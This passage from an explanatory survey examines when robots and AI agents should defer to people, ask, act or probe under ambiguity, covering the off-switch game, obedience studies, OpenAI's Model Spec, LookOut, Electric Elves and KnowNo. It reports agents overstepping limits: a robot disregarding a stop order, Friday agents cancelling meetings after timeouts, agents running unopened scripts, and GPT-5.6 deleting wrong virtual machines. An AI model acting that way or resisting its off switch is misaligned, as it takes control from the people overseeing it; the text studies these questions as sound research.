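Without the person's input, the robot's best option is to switch off, which is worth 0. Deferring to the person is worth 20, and all of that gain comes from cases where the person tells the robot to go ahead. A default stop is therefore worth much more if the person can easily tell the robot to continue than if the stop ends the task.

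In this game, waiting does no harm and deferring is worth 20. If instead the person takes ten seconds to reply and each second lowers the payoff by 1, deferring is still worth 10. If each second lowers it by 2, the delay cancels the entire gain. The robot should therefore defer only while the total loss from delay is below 20, assuming that the loss is the same whatever the person decides. If delay matters only when the action would have helped, as in the roadside example, the loss occurs only half the time, so deferring is worthwhile until the loss reaches 40.

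A robot gains less from deferring when it is more confident in its action. If the action has a 90% chance of being worth +40, acting at once is worth 30 on average and deferring is worth 36. Deferring gains only 6, so it is no longer worthwhile if it takes a ten-second wait that loses 1 per second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the rule that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. The 7 that the car could gain by learning the officer's meaning is also an expected gain from information.

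### When the person makes mistakes

Deferring is worth less when the person makes mistakes. If the person in the example gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whether the action would help or harm, deferring at even odds is worth 15 instead of 20. If the person is wrong 40% of the time, deferring is no better than switching off. For the 90% confident robot, deferring is worse than acting at once if the person is wrong more than one time in seven.

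Misreading a person's answer does as much damage as receiving a wrong one. In the off-switch game, the robot always knows what the person has chosen, but a car that defers to an officer has to interpret another gesture. If it misreads one reply in ten, it loses as much as if the officer were wrong one time in ten.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool alone. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether it is driving badly, so it would be irresponsible to show the child "a big red off switch". The researchers also modelled people who make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. Such people judge emergencies better than minor choices, but the model doesn't include the effect of having only seconds to decide.

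A robot that is sure it knows what a person wants has little reason to accept correction, even though it may be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) examines a case in which the robot uses a person's signal to estimate what they want. If the person reasons imperfectly, the robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what they want.

Designers can't solve this by making a robot doubt everything. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and achieve less, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance, since a robot that is too uncertain defers too often to be useful.

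*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers orders instead of an off switch. It compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers what a person wants from their orders, then does whatever best serves that. When the person sometimes gives bad orders, the second robot does better on average if its model of the person is right, but it must sometimes disobey to do so. The more erratic the person, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to learn, because each order is weaker evidence of what the person wants.

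The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. For example, a cleaning robot's model might cover dust and electricity use but not noise. If its owner tells it to stop vacuuming because a baby is asleep, none of the preferences the robot can represent would make stopping the best choice, so it treats the order as a mistake and carries on. Milli and colleagues found that a robot with this kind of gap obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys. A robot whose model includes irrelevant considerations obeys more than it should, but still does better than one that always obeys.

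Milli and colleagues also proposed a way for a robot to detect when its model of a person's preferences is missing something. One of their methods for inferring preferences should lead a robot to follow nearly all first orders, before it has learned much about the person. If a robot using this method would often disobey first orders, its model is probably incomplete and it should fall back on obedience. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but designers should err on the side of obedience while the models remain unreliable.

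A conservative default can help when the agent's list of possible meanings for an ambiguous signal doesn't include the right one. The probabilities will still add up to 100%, and the leading candidate may look convincing. A rule to stop when a person seems to object will work even if the agent can't think of a reason for the objection.

### When the person and the agent know different things

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues dropped this assumption and found that a helpful agent sometimes does better by not deferring, even to a perfectly rational person.

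In the paper's main example, a person wants an agent to delete some files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the person knows which. The agent's code works properly on only one version, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
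| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always asks before running the code, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which gives an average result of 1. The pair can average 1.75 if the agent runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The older code can do little harm, and if the agent asked about it, the person would refuse in the case where it works.

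The agent could also tell the person which code it has. The person would then approve only when code and computer matched, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues show that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. When time is short, though, the agent may be able to say only a few words. Garber and colleagues also found that limited communication can lead the agent to defer less often under the best joint plan, as can giving the person more information or the agent less.

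An officer directing traffic can see vehicles that a self-driving car can't, but the car may detect a child crouching by its front wheel whom the officer hasn't seen. If the officer waves the car on, it should stay where it is, because the officer might have signalled "stop" if they had known about the child.

These results don't justify skipping the question in general, because Garber and colleagues assume that the agent and the person want exactly the same outcome and both know the payoffs. An agent that wrongly believed its code was harmless would also run it without asking. The agents that tidied a folder by running a script they hadn't opened made roughly this mistake.

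### OpenAI's written rules for cases of doubt

OpenAI gives its models different instructions for conversation and for action. If a user's intent is unclear in conversation, a model should offer "a robust answer or a safe guess", state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate, but avoid trivial ones. It should assume that the user wants roughly what an average reasonable person would want, which is close to acting on the most likely meaning.

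OpenAI instructs agents to minimize the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding when a user's goals are unclear. This resembles the rule of minimizing expected loss, except that it focuses on losses that can't be undone. A ten-minute delay would count for little unless it caused lasting harm.

OpenAI wants a model to lean towards asking the user before it does anything that could have serious consequences if the instruction may conflict with what the user otherwise seems to want. The same applies if the user may have made a slip, such as leaving out a "not", or if the instruction may have come from somewhere else, such as a web page that the user pasted in without reading closely.

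The *Model Spec* requires an agent and its user to share an understanding of what the agent may do, what side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. The agent must stay within those limits even if exceeding them seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI warns against limits so narrow that people start approving every request automatically. If two of the spec's most basic rules conflict, the model should default to inaction.

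The default can be as mild as a pause. In one example, a voice assistant is explaining the colours of the sky when the user says "See you later, Terry!" The assistant pauses and listens. The user explains that the remark was meant for someone else, and the assistant continues from where it left off. The pause was unnecessary, but it took only a moment, and continuing to talk would have annoyed the user if they had wanted to end the conversation.

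OpenAI added its rules on permission and side effects in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Its summaries of later updates, the most recent from August 2026, list no major change to these rules. OpenAI's models do not always follow them. For example, GPT-5.6 broke them when it deleted the wrong virtual machines.

The rules mainly treat time as a limit on the agent's authority, through the shutdown timer and an optional deadline for finishing a task. OpenAI also treats speed and side effects as a tradeoff, and tells models to clarify the user's preference when practical. If uncertainty remains, the model should make reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable in any plausible scenario, and avoid significant risks the user hasn't approved.

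The file-deleting agent can follow this advice by pausing its script, since a pause is acceptable whichever file the user meant. The car with an ambulance behind it has no option that is acceptable whichever signal the officer meant. A patient could die if the car waits when the officer meant "come", and someone could be injured if it proceeds when the officer meant "stop".

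## Asking a person

An officer who raises an arm knows what the gesture meant, and a user who says "not that one" knows which file they meant. Asking them can settle in seconds what more computation would not, and it usually does less harm than a wrong guess. If a software agent pauses its script to ask which file to keep, the user spends a moment typing a name, but they may lose a week's work if the agent guesses and erases the wrong file.

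Asking also helps when the agent's list of possible meanings is incomplete. The officer may have meant "pull over to the kerb", but the car's list has only "come" and "stop".

The drawback of asking is that delay keeps causing harm until an answer arrives. Answer time is the time from an agent's question to a usable reply. Suppose the driverless car can question the officer through a loudspeaker and always gets a correct answer. Each second of waiting has an expected loss of 0.7 on the ordinary road and 14 with the ambulance behind the car.

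| | Best choice without asking | Answer in 4 seconds | Answer in 15 seconds | Asking is better if the answer takes less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ambulance | Hold (7) | 2.8 | 10.5 | 10 seconds |
| Ambulance behind | Proceed (30) | 56 | 210 | about 2.1 seconds |

With the ambulance there, the officer would have to hear the question, understand it and reply in roughly the time it takes to ask it. Mistakes further reduce the advantage of asking. On the ordinary road, a four-second question is no better than holding if the car ends up with the wrong answer about one time in nine.

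### The two thresholds in LookOut

While designing LookOut, his email assistant, Horvitz worked out when a program should ask the user. Each time the user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead and opened the calendar or drafted an appointment.

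If *p* is the probability that the user wants the service, each of the three choices has an expected utility of

eu(choice) = *p* × u(choice, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(choice, unwanted)

On a graph against *p*, this gives three straight lines. Doing nothing is best when *p* is near 0, and acting is best when *p* is near 1. Asking usually lies between them. A needless question annoys the user less than an unwanted appointment, but a user who does want an appointment would get it faster without the question. The line for asking therefore crosses the other two at different points, which gives two threshold probabilities:

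- Between inaction and dialogue, the threshold is *a* / (*a* + *b*). Here *a* is what a question loses compared with doing nothing when the user doesn't want the service, and *b* is what it gains when the user does.
- Between dialogue and action, the threshold is *c* / (*c* + *d*). Here *c* is what a question saves compared with acting when the user doesn't want the service, and *d* is what it loses when the user does.

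Suppose an unwanted appointment does the user 10 units of harm, a missed one does 5, and a question does 1 whether or not the user wants the appointment. Then *a* is 1 and *b* is 4, so LookOut should start asking when the probability that the user wants the appointment reaches 20%. Since *c* is 9 and *d* is 1, it should act without asking at 90%. If it couldn't ask, it would have a single threshold of 67%.

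The range in which LookOut should ask depends on how much a question bothers the user. If the user is concentrating on something else and the penalty for a question is 3, LookOut should ask only between 60% and 70%. If the penalty is more than about 3.3, it should never ask.

On the ordinary road, asking a four-second question is better than holding, whatever the probability of "come", because asking loses nothing if the officer meant "stop". The car should proceed without asking only if the probability of "come" is above 96%. With the ambulance behind the car, that threshold falls to 56%, so at 70% the car should go without asking. If the software had put "come" at only 50%, the car should have asked, despite the delay.

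Users could set LookOut's thresholds themselves or supply the utilities and let the program calculate the thresholds. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to language-model agents in *Value of Information*. They argue that fixed confidence thresholds need retuning for every task, so their agents estimate the value of an answer each time and weigh it against the effort required of the user.

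LookOut's wait for a reply depended on the estimated probability that the user wanted help, and it grew longer if the microphone picked up a "hmmm" or an "uh". If no reply came, the animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with a long message than with a short one before they accepted help, so LookOut waited longer to offer help with longer messages.

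### Electric Elves and the five-minute limit

LookOut could withdraw safely because nobody else was waiting for the answer. Silence is harder to handle when other people depend on the decision. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe Electric Elves, a system they ran in their own research group at the University of Southern California in the early 2000s. Each researcher had a software assistant named Friday, which rescheduled meetings, found speakers and ordered lunch. The hardest thing it regularly had to decide was whether its user would get to a meeting on time.

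At first, each Friday learned two sets of rules from its user's past choices. One predicted what the user would want, and the other determined whether Friday should decide alone or ask the user. If it had to ask, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer. Meanwhile, colleagues waited in the meeting room, and sometimes the answer never came.

The researchers then added a timeout action, which is what an agent does if no answer comes before a set limit. After five minutes of silence, Friday made the decision itself. This worked better at first, but when the system ran around the clock it made some serious mistakes:

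- Pynadath's Friday asked about the group's weekly research meeting, got no reply in time and wrongly cancelled it.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after a timeout.
- Another Friday postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.

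In the first two cases, Friday asked because its rules said that the user should decide. After five minutes of silence, it took a step that was hard to reverse, even though the silence had not improved its judgment. The repeated postponements, by contrast, each followed a rule that Friday had learned correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else, which grew with every repetition. A single four-hour postponement would have delayed the meeting about as much and disturbed people only once.

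### Planning what to do if nobody answers

Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent should plan the whole sequence of steps before it asks anyone. This plan, which they called a transfer-of-control strategy, sets out who may make the decision and for how long, and when the agent should change arrangements with other people to gain time. A Friday agent might give its user five minutes to answer, postpone the meeting, ask again, and then decide for itself if it still has no answer. The plan ends as soon as somebody decides.

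The expected utility of that plan has three parts, one for each period in which a decision could come:

EU = ∫₀^Δ P(*t*) × [Q_user(*t*) − W(*t*)] d*t*

+ ∫_Δ^T P(*t*) × [Q_user(*t*) − W(Δ) − (W(*t* − V) − W(Δ − V)) − K] d*t*

+ ∫_T^∞ P(*t*) d*t* × [Q_agent(T) − W(Δ) − (W(T − V) − W(Δ − V)) − K]

The first line covers replies that arrive before the agent postpones the meeting at time Δ. P(*t*) is the probability density of a reply at time *t*, and the integral sums over all the moments in that period. Q_user(*t*) is the expected quality of the user's decision. W(*t*) is the harm that waiting has done by time *t*, such as wasting the time of people sitting in the meeting room.

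The second line covers replies between the postponement and time T, when the agent stops waiting. W(Δ) is the harm already done before the postponement. After it, harm accrues as if the time were V earlier, so further waiting adds only W(*t* − V) − W(Δ − V). K is the cost of the postponement itself.

The third line covers the case in which the user hasn't replied by T. Its integral is the probability of this. The agent then decides, so its own expected quality, Q_agent(T), replaces the user's.

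This example illustrates how much the plan matters. Scerri and colleagues estimated that users took five minutes on average to answer a message on their office computer and an hour on a handheld device. As in their model, suppose that a user who hasn't yet replied is equally likely to do so in any given minute. The other details are invented. Friday asks when the meeting is due to start, and the user's decision is worth 10 while Friday's is worth 2. The harm from waiting is 0.1 times the square of the number of minutes since the start, or 2.5 after five minutes. Postponing the meeting by an hour causes a harm of 3, and Friday decides at the new starting time if the user hasn't answered by then.

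| Plan | User in the office | User on a handheld |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Ask for five minutes, then decide | 5.7 | 0.3 |
| Ask for five minutes, postpone, ask again, then decide | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| Postpone at once, ask, then decide | 7.0 | 4.1 |

The five-minute limit is tolerable for users in the office, who reply within it 63% of the time. Users on a handheld do so only 8% of the time, so Friday would usually keep everyone waiting and then make the poor decision it could have made at the start. The best plan is for Friday to try a quick question first if the user is in the office, and to postpone straight away if the user is out.

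A timeout isn't always right. Scerri and colleagues showed that an agent should take a decision back only once the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the person's judgment over its own. If harm builds up at a steady rate and a reply stays equally likely in every minute, that balance never changes, so an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting.

Postponing a decision to wait for a reply is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate, because it is unnecessary if the user is about to reply and pointless if a reply is very unlikely. No single number of postponements is best in all cases, since each number is right in some situation.

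The group rebuilt the Fridays with a planning method called a Markov decision process, which chooses each step based on its possible consequences. Over several months, the new Fridays made thousands of choices about whether to ask or decide. Scerri and colleagues judged these choices consistently sensible, although they were judging their own system. Users could also forbid particular actions or insist on making certain decisions themselves.

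The file-deleting agent can gain time by pausing its script, and the car might do so by pulling aside to let the ambulance pass. Pulling aside and then asking a four-second question would be better than proceeding at once only if the car could clear the way in under two seconds.

### How people choose between acting and asking

In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people ask more when they are less certain and when a mistake would do more harm.

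In the first experiment, 125 people read short scenes, such as one in which a customer walks into a bar and asks what drinks there are. The bar had either four drinks or eight, half of them alcoholic. The customer was either as likely to want an alcoholic drink as a non-alcoholic one, or almost certain to want one kind. Participants could ask what the customer wanted, list every drink, or list only one kind.

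With eight drinks, participants asked more often when they didn't know the customer's taste (log-odds effect 1.58, 95% credible interval 0.75 to 2.48). With four drinks, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked. When uncertain, they more often listed all the drinks instead, which took little effort and was bound to include the right one. An easy response that works for every interpretation can therefore make a question unnecessary.

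In the second experiment, 118 people rated how likely they would be to respond in various ways to a request. In one scene, a friend says, "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. A mistake there would mean opening the wrong cabinet, while in a scene with higher stakes it would mean breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

| Change in the situation | Rating for asking (out of 100) | Rating for acting (out of 100) |
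|---|---|---|
| From one possible meaning to two | +19.9 | −25.9 |
| From two possible meanings to three | No clear change | −7.9 |
| From a minor mistake to a serious one | +4.5 | −6.6 |

Participants were much more willing to ask once there was any doubt, but adding a third possibility did not make them more willing. The seriousness of a mistake mattered less than whether there was any doubt. Ratings for acting fell, but the drop is harder to interpret because participants rated each cabinet separately and may have spread their ratings over more cabinets.

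Tsvilodub and colleagues used expected regret to explain the results of the first experiment. Expected regret is how much a person stands to lose by acting now instead of with full information. In the car example, it is the 7 that the car could gain by learning what the officer means. In their model, the probability of asking rises smoothly as expected regret passes a certain level. A version of the model that ignored the effort of listing every drink fitted the answers much worse.

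The researchers didn't vary time pressure or the downside of asking, so the experiments don't show whether people would still ask with an ambulance behind them. A habit of asking at the first sign of doubt would serve them badly in that situation.

Language models differ widely in how often they ask for clarification. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-5 asked after 23.8% of written instructions to place a piece, GPT-5.5 after 8.8% and GPT-4.1 after 1.6%. Developers can train a model to ask more or less often.

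### KnowNo: asking when more than one option remains

Horvitz's thresholds are only as reliable as the probabilities they use, and language models are often overconfident. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask for help. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique for deciding how many possible answers to keep under consideration, based on the model's past errors.

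Suppose a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The software keeps every option whose probability reaches a cutoff.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, it asks the person to choose among them.

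The cutoff comes from 400 practice cases for which people have marked the right answer. For each case, the software notes the probability that the model gave to that answer. If the designers want the right answer to survive at least 85% of the time, they set the cutoff so that it would have survived in at least 341 of the 400 cases. (Ren and colleagues made it slightly stricter, to allow for an unlucky choice of practice cases.)

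An overconfident model often gives the right answer a low probability. This lowers the cutoff, so the robot keeps more options and asks more questions. The 85% guarantee therefore holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, as long as new cases resemble the practice ones and people answer correctly.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot in an office kitchen, using Google's PaLM 2 language model. The robot chose the right plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases. A simpler method, which added options until their probabilities reached a set total, needed help in 81% of cases to match that success rate. A robot that never asked chose the right plan 62% of the time. With GPT-3.5, which suited the method less well, KnowNo still reached 87% in a test without the physical robot, but it asked in 86% of cases. Both models are long out of date, and so are these rates, but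 researchers still build on the method.

The guarantee counts every error equally and does not account for time. Suppose the driverless car used a cutoff of 0.15. With "come" at 70% and "stop" at 30%, both meanings would be above the cutoff and the car would ask, which is right on the ordinary road if the officer answers within ten seconds. With the ambulance behind it, the car would still ask, although asking and getting an answer in four seconds has an expected loss of 56, compared with 30 for proceeding.

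If the software gave "come" a probability of 86%, only "come" would remain as an option, and the car would set off without asking. Setting off would have an expected loss of 14, compared with 3.4 for asking a four-second question. Designers can require a higher success rate, but the robot will then also ask more often about trivial choices.

### Fewer and better questions

Later researchers have mostly tried to eliminate unnecessary questions. Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, found that KnowNo asked for help on 51.3% of unambiguous tasks. Their method first shows the language model worked examples of how to reason about similar instructions. With the same 85% target, it asked for help on only 6.4% of those tasks. When it didn't ask, 21.6% of its choices were wrong, compared with 35.3% of KnowNo's.

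The same model did even better when it named the acceptable options without conformal prediction. It never asked needlessly, and 3.8% of its confident choices were wrong. However, that version gave a designer no guarantee about its error rate on new tasks.

A question is also pointless if every likely answer would lead to the same action. Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, give the example of a robot that can't tell whether a person is sorting "vegetables" or "produce". Both go in the same bin, so the robot has no reason to ask. Their method groups the possible intentions by the action they call for, and the robot asks only if more than one action remains. Designers can also limit how often the robot asks.

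In a simulation, a robot car and a human-driven car had to avoid meeting in a narrow hallway. With this method, the robot asked the human in 27% of runs, compared with 58% for KnowNo, and the two methods succeeded about equally often (86% and 87%). The simulated human always revealed the true intention when asked.

Sometimes the robot understands the request but can't carry it out. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this by having a robot arm predict the results of ten possible movements before it acts. A language model then compares descriptions of those results with the instruction. If several results might be what the person wants, the robot asks. If the only option left is "none of the above", it asks a person to take the controls and correct its movement, and later learns from the correction.

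In tests on two tasks, asking a person raised the success rate on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over a version that simply relied on the language model. The difference amounts to three trials, since there were 20 of each kind.

The wording of a question matters too. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) studied requests such as "bring me a book" when several books are in view. Their software asks about the visible feature that would narrow the choice most. If two features are equally good, it asks about the one that people remember more easily, according to a survey of 1,200 people. For most objects, that was colour or printed text, while size and material ranked near the bottom.

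One of the resulting questions was "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?" On its own, the same vision-language model described the shelf, mentioned a particular title and then asked which book to bring. The software identified the right object 88.5% of the time from people's answers to the simpler questions, compared with 79.4% for the model's own questions. Participants also found the simpler questions easier to answer. Terashima and colleagues didn't report how long people took to answer, which would matter most when a car has an ambulance behind it.

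## Making a small move to see how the person reacts

An officer at a noisy junction may not hear a question from a car's loudspeaker, or may not speak the language it uses. But most officers will react if the car starts to roll. One who meant "come" will probably keep waving, and one who meant "stop" will probably push out a palm or shout. This can take just two seconds. As with a question, the officer can also give an answer the car hadn't considered, by pointing to where it should go.

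The movement also informs the officer. A stationary car doesn't show how its software has read the gesture, but if the car creeps forward, the officer can see that the software has tentatively read it as permission to go, and can correct any misunderstanding. Human drivers communicate through movement all the time. *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) describes how road users make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests by the way they move.

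### Choosing a movement for what it will reveal

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, turned this habit into a method. They wanted a driverless car to find out whether the driver of a nearby car was attentive or distracted. Most earlier software watched other drivers and updated its estimate as they moved. The new software also chose its own movements for the reactions they would provoke:

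1. The car holds a probability for each type of driver.
2. For each movement it could make, it predicts how each type would respond. It assumes that drivers do what best serves their own goals, and that distracted drivers give less weight to avoiding a crash.
3. It picks a movement that should leave it less uncertain, while still avoiding collisions.
4. It watches the reaction, updates the probabilities and plans again.

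The update in the last step is

b′(φ) ∝ b(φ) × P(u_H | x, u_R, φ)

Here φ is the type of driver, and b(φ) and b′(φ) are the probabilities of that type before and after the reaction. The last term is the probability that a driver of that type would respond with u_H when the cars are in positions x and the driverless car does u_R.

Suppose the car assigns a 50% probability to the other driver being attentive, then edges towards that driver's lane. If an attentive driver would brake 80% of the time and a distracted one 10% of the time, braking raises the probability that the driver is attentive to 89%, and not braking lowers it to 18%. If the car had stayed in its lane, either kind of driver would have driven straight on, and the car would have learned almost nothing.

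Sadigh and colleagues measured uncertainty with entropy, a quantity that is highest when all types are equally likely and zero when the car is certain. At each step the car's reward is

r = H(b) − H(b′) + λ × r_goal

The first two terms are the fall in entropy. The last is the reward for ordinary good driving, with a weight λ that the researchers set by experiment.

They tried the method in three situations: edging into another driver's lane on a highway, braking slightly in front of a driver, and inching into a junction. In simulation, the car that made these moves judged whether the driver was attentive more accurately than a car that only watched. The car that only watched sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones, or attentive drivers for distracted ones.

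Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, either keeping their eyes on the road or playing a game on a phone. Averaged over probing and watching, the software put the probability that the driver was attentive at 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Probing separated the two groups significantly better than watching did. If the driver was on the phone, the car changed course after the driver's reaction, returning to its own lane or backing out of the junction.

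This test was small. It was also easy in one respect, because the software considered only two types of driver and the researchers had told each participant which type to be. An officer's possible intentions are harder to sort into distinct types.

### What later planners added

A car rewarded for reducing its uncertainty can end up collecting information it doesn't need, because it gets the reward even when nothing it learns would change what it does. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) compared a planner that sought information as a separate goal with one that probed only as much as this helped it drive better later. In repeated simulations of a car overtaking a human driver, both planners reduced their uncertainty and had few collisions, but the second consistently performed better overall.

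*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) added a limit on risk. Its planner simulates the possible results of a movement, averages the worst 5% and rejects the movement if that average is too bad. The researchers compared it with three earlier planners, including the one from *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), in 500 simulated lane merges and 500 simulated crossings of a junction without signals.

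| Planner | Safe merges | Average time to merge | Safe crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, no risk limit (2023) | 82% | 6.8 seconds | 78% |
| Risk limit, no probing | 87% | 4.7 seconds | 84% |
| Probing with several predictions of the other driver's path | 92% | 5.3 seconds | 88% |
| Probing with a risk limit (2026) | 96% | 2.0 seconds | 94% |

The last planner still failed in about 30 of its 500 crossings, far too many for a real road. In fast, dense traffic, the car sometimes crashed because it had no room for a useful probe and misjudged an aggressive driver. Real drivers may also react less predictably to probing than the simulated ones did.

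A probe can also advance the task. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), a robot helps cook one of 30 meals without knowing which. If the ingredients so far suit either a salad or a stew, the robot fetches the remaining ones that both need. The person's next step is then to put the kale in the bowl for a salad or in the pan for a stew, which reveals the dish.

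The average recipe took 18.7 steps. In simulation, this robot and its partner needed 0.7 extra steps, compared with 7.0 for a method based on the 2016 work. That older method often fetched things the dish didn't need. The researchers also ran two trials on a real robot, with one of them as the cook. The new method took one extra step in the first trial and three in the second, while the other methods took seven to ten. The new method assumes the cook never changes their mind. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) applies a similar approach to people whose goals do change.

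*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) uses one planner to choose between moving and asking. A robot looking for an object that a person described can ask an open question, ask whether a particular object is the right one, move an obstacle or pick something up. The planner chooses whichever action should reduce the robot's uncertainty most efficiently.

### Movements that people can read

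A probe works only if the person understands it. Roboticists call a movement legible if it reveals its goal early, and predictable if it is what someone who already knows the goal would expect. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of an arm reaching for one of two neighbouring objects. A straight path is efficient and predictable, but an observer can't tell until late which object the arm is heading for. A path that swings out to one side is longer but more legible. The usual measure is

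Legibility = ∫ P(g* | ξ₀→ₜ) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

P(g* | ξ₀→ₜ) is the probability that an observer assigns to the true goal after seeing the movement up to time t, and f(t) gives more weight to early moments. Suppose the observer's probabilities at four moments are 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 for the straight path and 0.7, 0.9, 0.95 and 1 for the curved one. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the straight path scores 0.56 and the curved one 0.84.

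*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites studies in which legible motion conveyed a robot's intent better and made people feel safer and more comfortable. However, *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) notes that exaggerating a movement can make it more legible but less predictable. A car that makes an exaggerated swerve to show that it plans to turn left may only alarm the officer.

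An unsure agent can also use a small move to show how unsure it is. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot whose movement shows its guess at the user's goal, while the amount of control it takes shows how confident it is in that guess. At the roadside, an agent can convey both by moving slowly, since the direction suggests "I think you mean come" and the speed suggests doubt.

People express doubt by hesitating, for instance when two of them reach for the same thing. Moon (2012), in *What should a robot do?*, recorded such movements and gave a robot arm the same pattern of acceleration. People recognised the arm's movement as hesitation, but compared with an abrupt stop, it made no significant difference to how well they worked with the robot or what they thought of it.

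A later design, from Moon's 2017 thesis *Negotiating with robots*, did better. The robot adjusted its hesitation in real time to what the person was doing, so that the two could settle who went first. This resolved conflicts faster and significantly improved the result of the shared task, without making it less safe. *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts* (Moon, Hashmi and colleagues, 2021) also reported positive results compared with a robot that simply stopped. The gesture seems to help much more when the robot responds to the person's reaction than when it only displays doubt.

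The move also has to be big enough to notice. *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots* (Reinhardt and Bengler, 2021) studied robots that back off to let a person through a narrow passage. Fifty people in virtual reality set how far robots of different sizes should reverse to make their meaning clear, and they chose longer distances for larger robots. The largest robot was only 1.2 metres long, so the result may not apply to cars, but it is a reason to doubt that an officer would notice a car creeping a few centimetres.

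### Creeping towards the officer

In the roadside example, suppose the car creeps forward for two seconds. The loss is 2 if the officer meant "come", because of the delay, and 5 if the officer meant "stop", because of the alarm and the small intrusion. The officer's reaction correctly shows which was meant nine times in ten. The car proceeds if the reaction is favourable, which raises the probability of "come" to 0.95, and stays where it is if the reaction is unfavourable, which lowers the probability to 0.21.

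| Officer meant | Reaction looks like | Probability | Loss | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Come" | "Come" | 0.63 | 2 | 1.26 |
| "Come" | "Stop" | 0.07 | 2 + 10 | 0.84 |
| "Stop" | "Stop" | 0.27 | 5 | 1.35 |
| "Stop" | "Come" | 0.03 | 5 + 100 | 3.15 |

The total is 6.6, barely better than the 7 for holding. Almost half of the 6.6 comes from the 3% chance that the officer meant "stop" and the car misreads the reaction.

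This small advantage disappears easily. Holding is better if the penalty for creeping when the officer meant "stop" is more than about 6.3, or if the officer's reaction correctly shows what they meant less than about 89% of the time. At 80%, even a favourable reaction leaves the probability of "come" just below the threshold of 0.91, so the car would hold whatever the officer did. Creeping would still cut the entropy of the car's belief by about a quarter, and a planner that rewards information for its own sake would score this as a success.

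If the car asks the officer a question, and this takes four seconds and gives the car the right answer nine times in ten, the expected loss is 6.5. Creeping forward is two seconds faster, but the risk of intruding when the officer meant "stop" adds about as much loss as the saved time removes. Creeping is therefore mainly useful when the officer can't hear a question or would take longer to answer one. Checking which way the officer is facing requires no movement and has an expected loss of 5.4.

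With the ambulance behind the car, creeping for two seconds loses 40 if the officer meant "come". This raises the total for creeping to 46.5, compared with 30 for proceeding at once. Creeping would be better only if it delayed the ambulance by less than about 0.8 seconds. The delay could be that short if the car covered ground it had to cover anyway, but that would not really be creeping.

### The case against testing people

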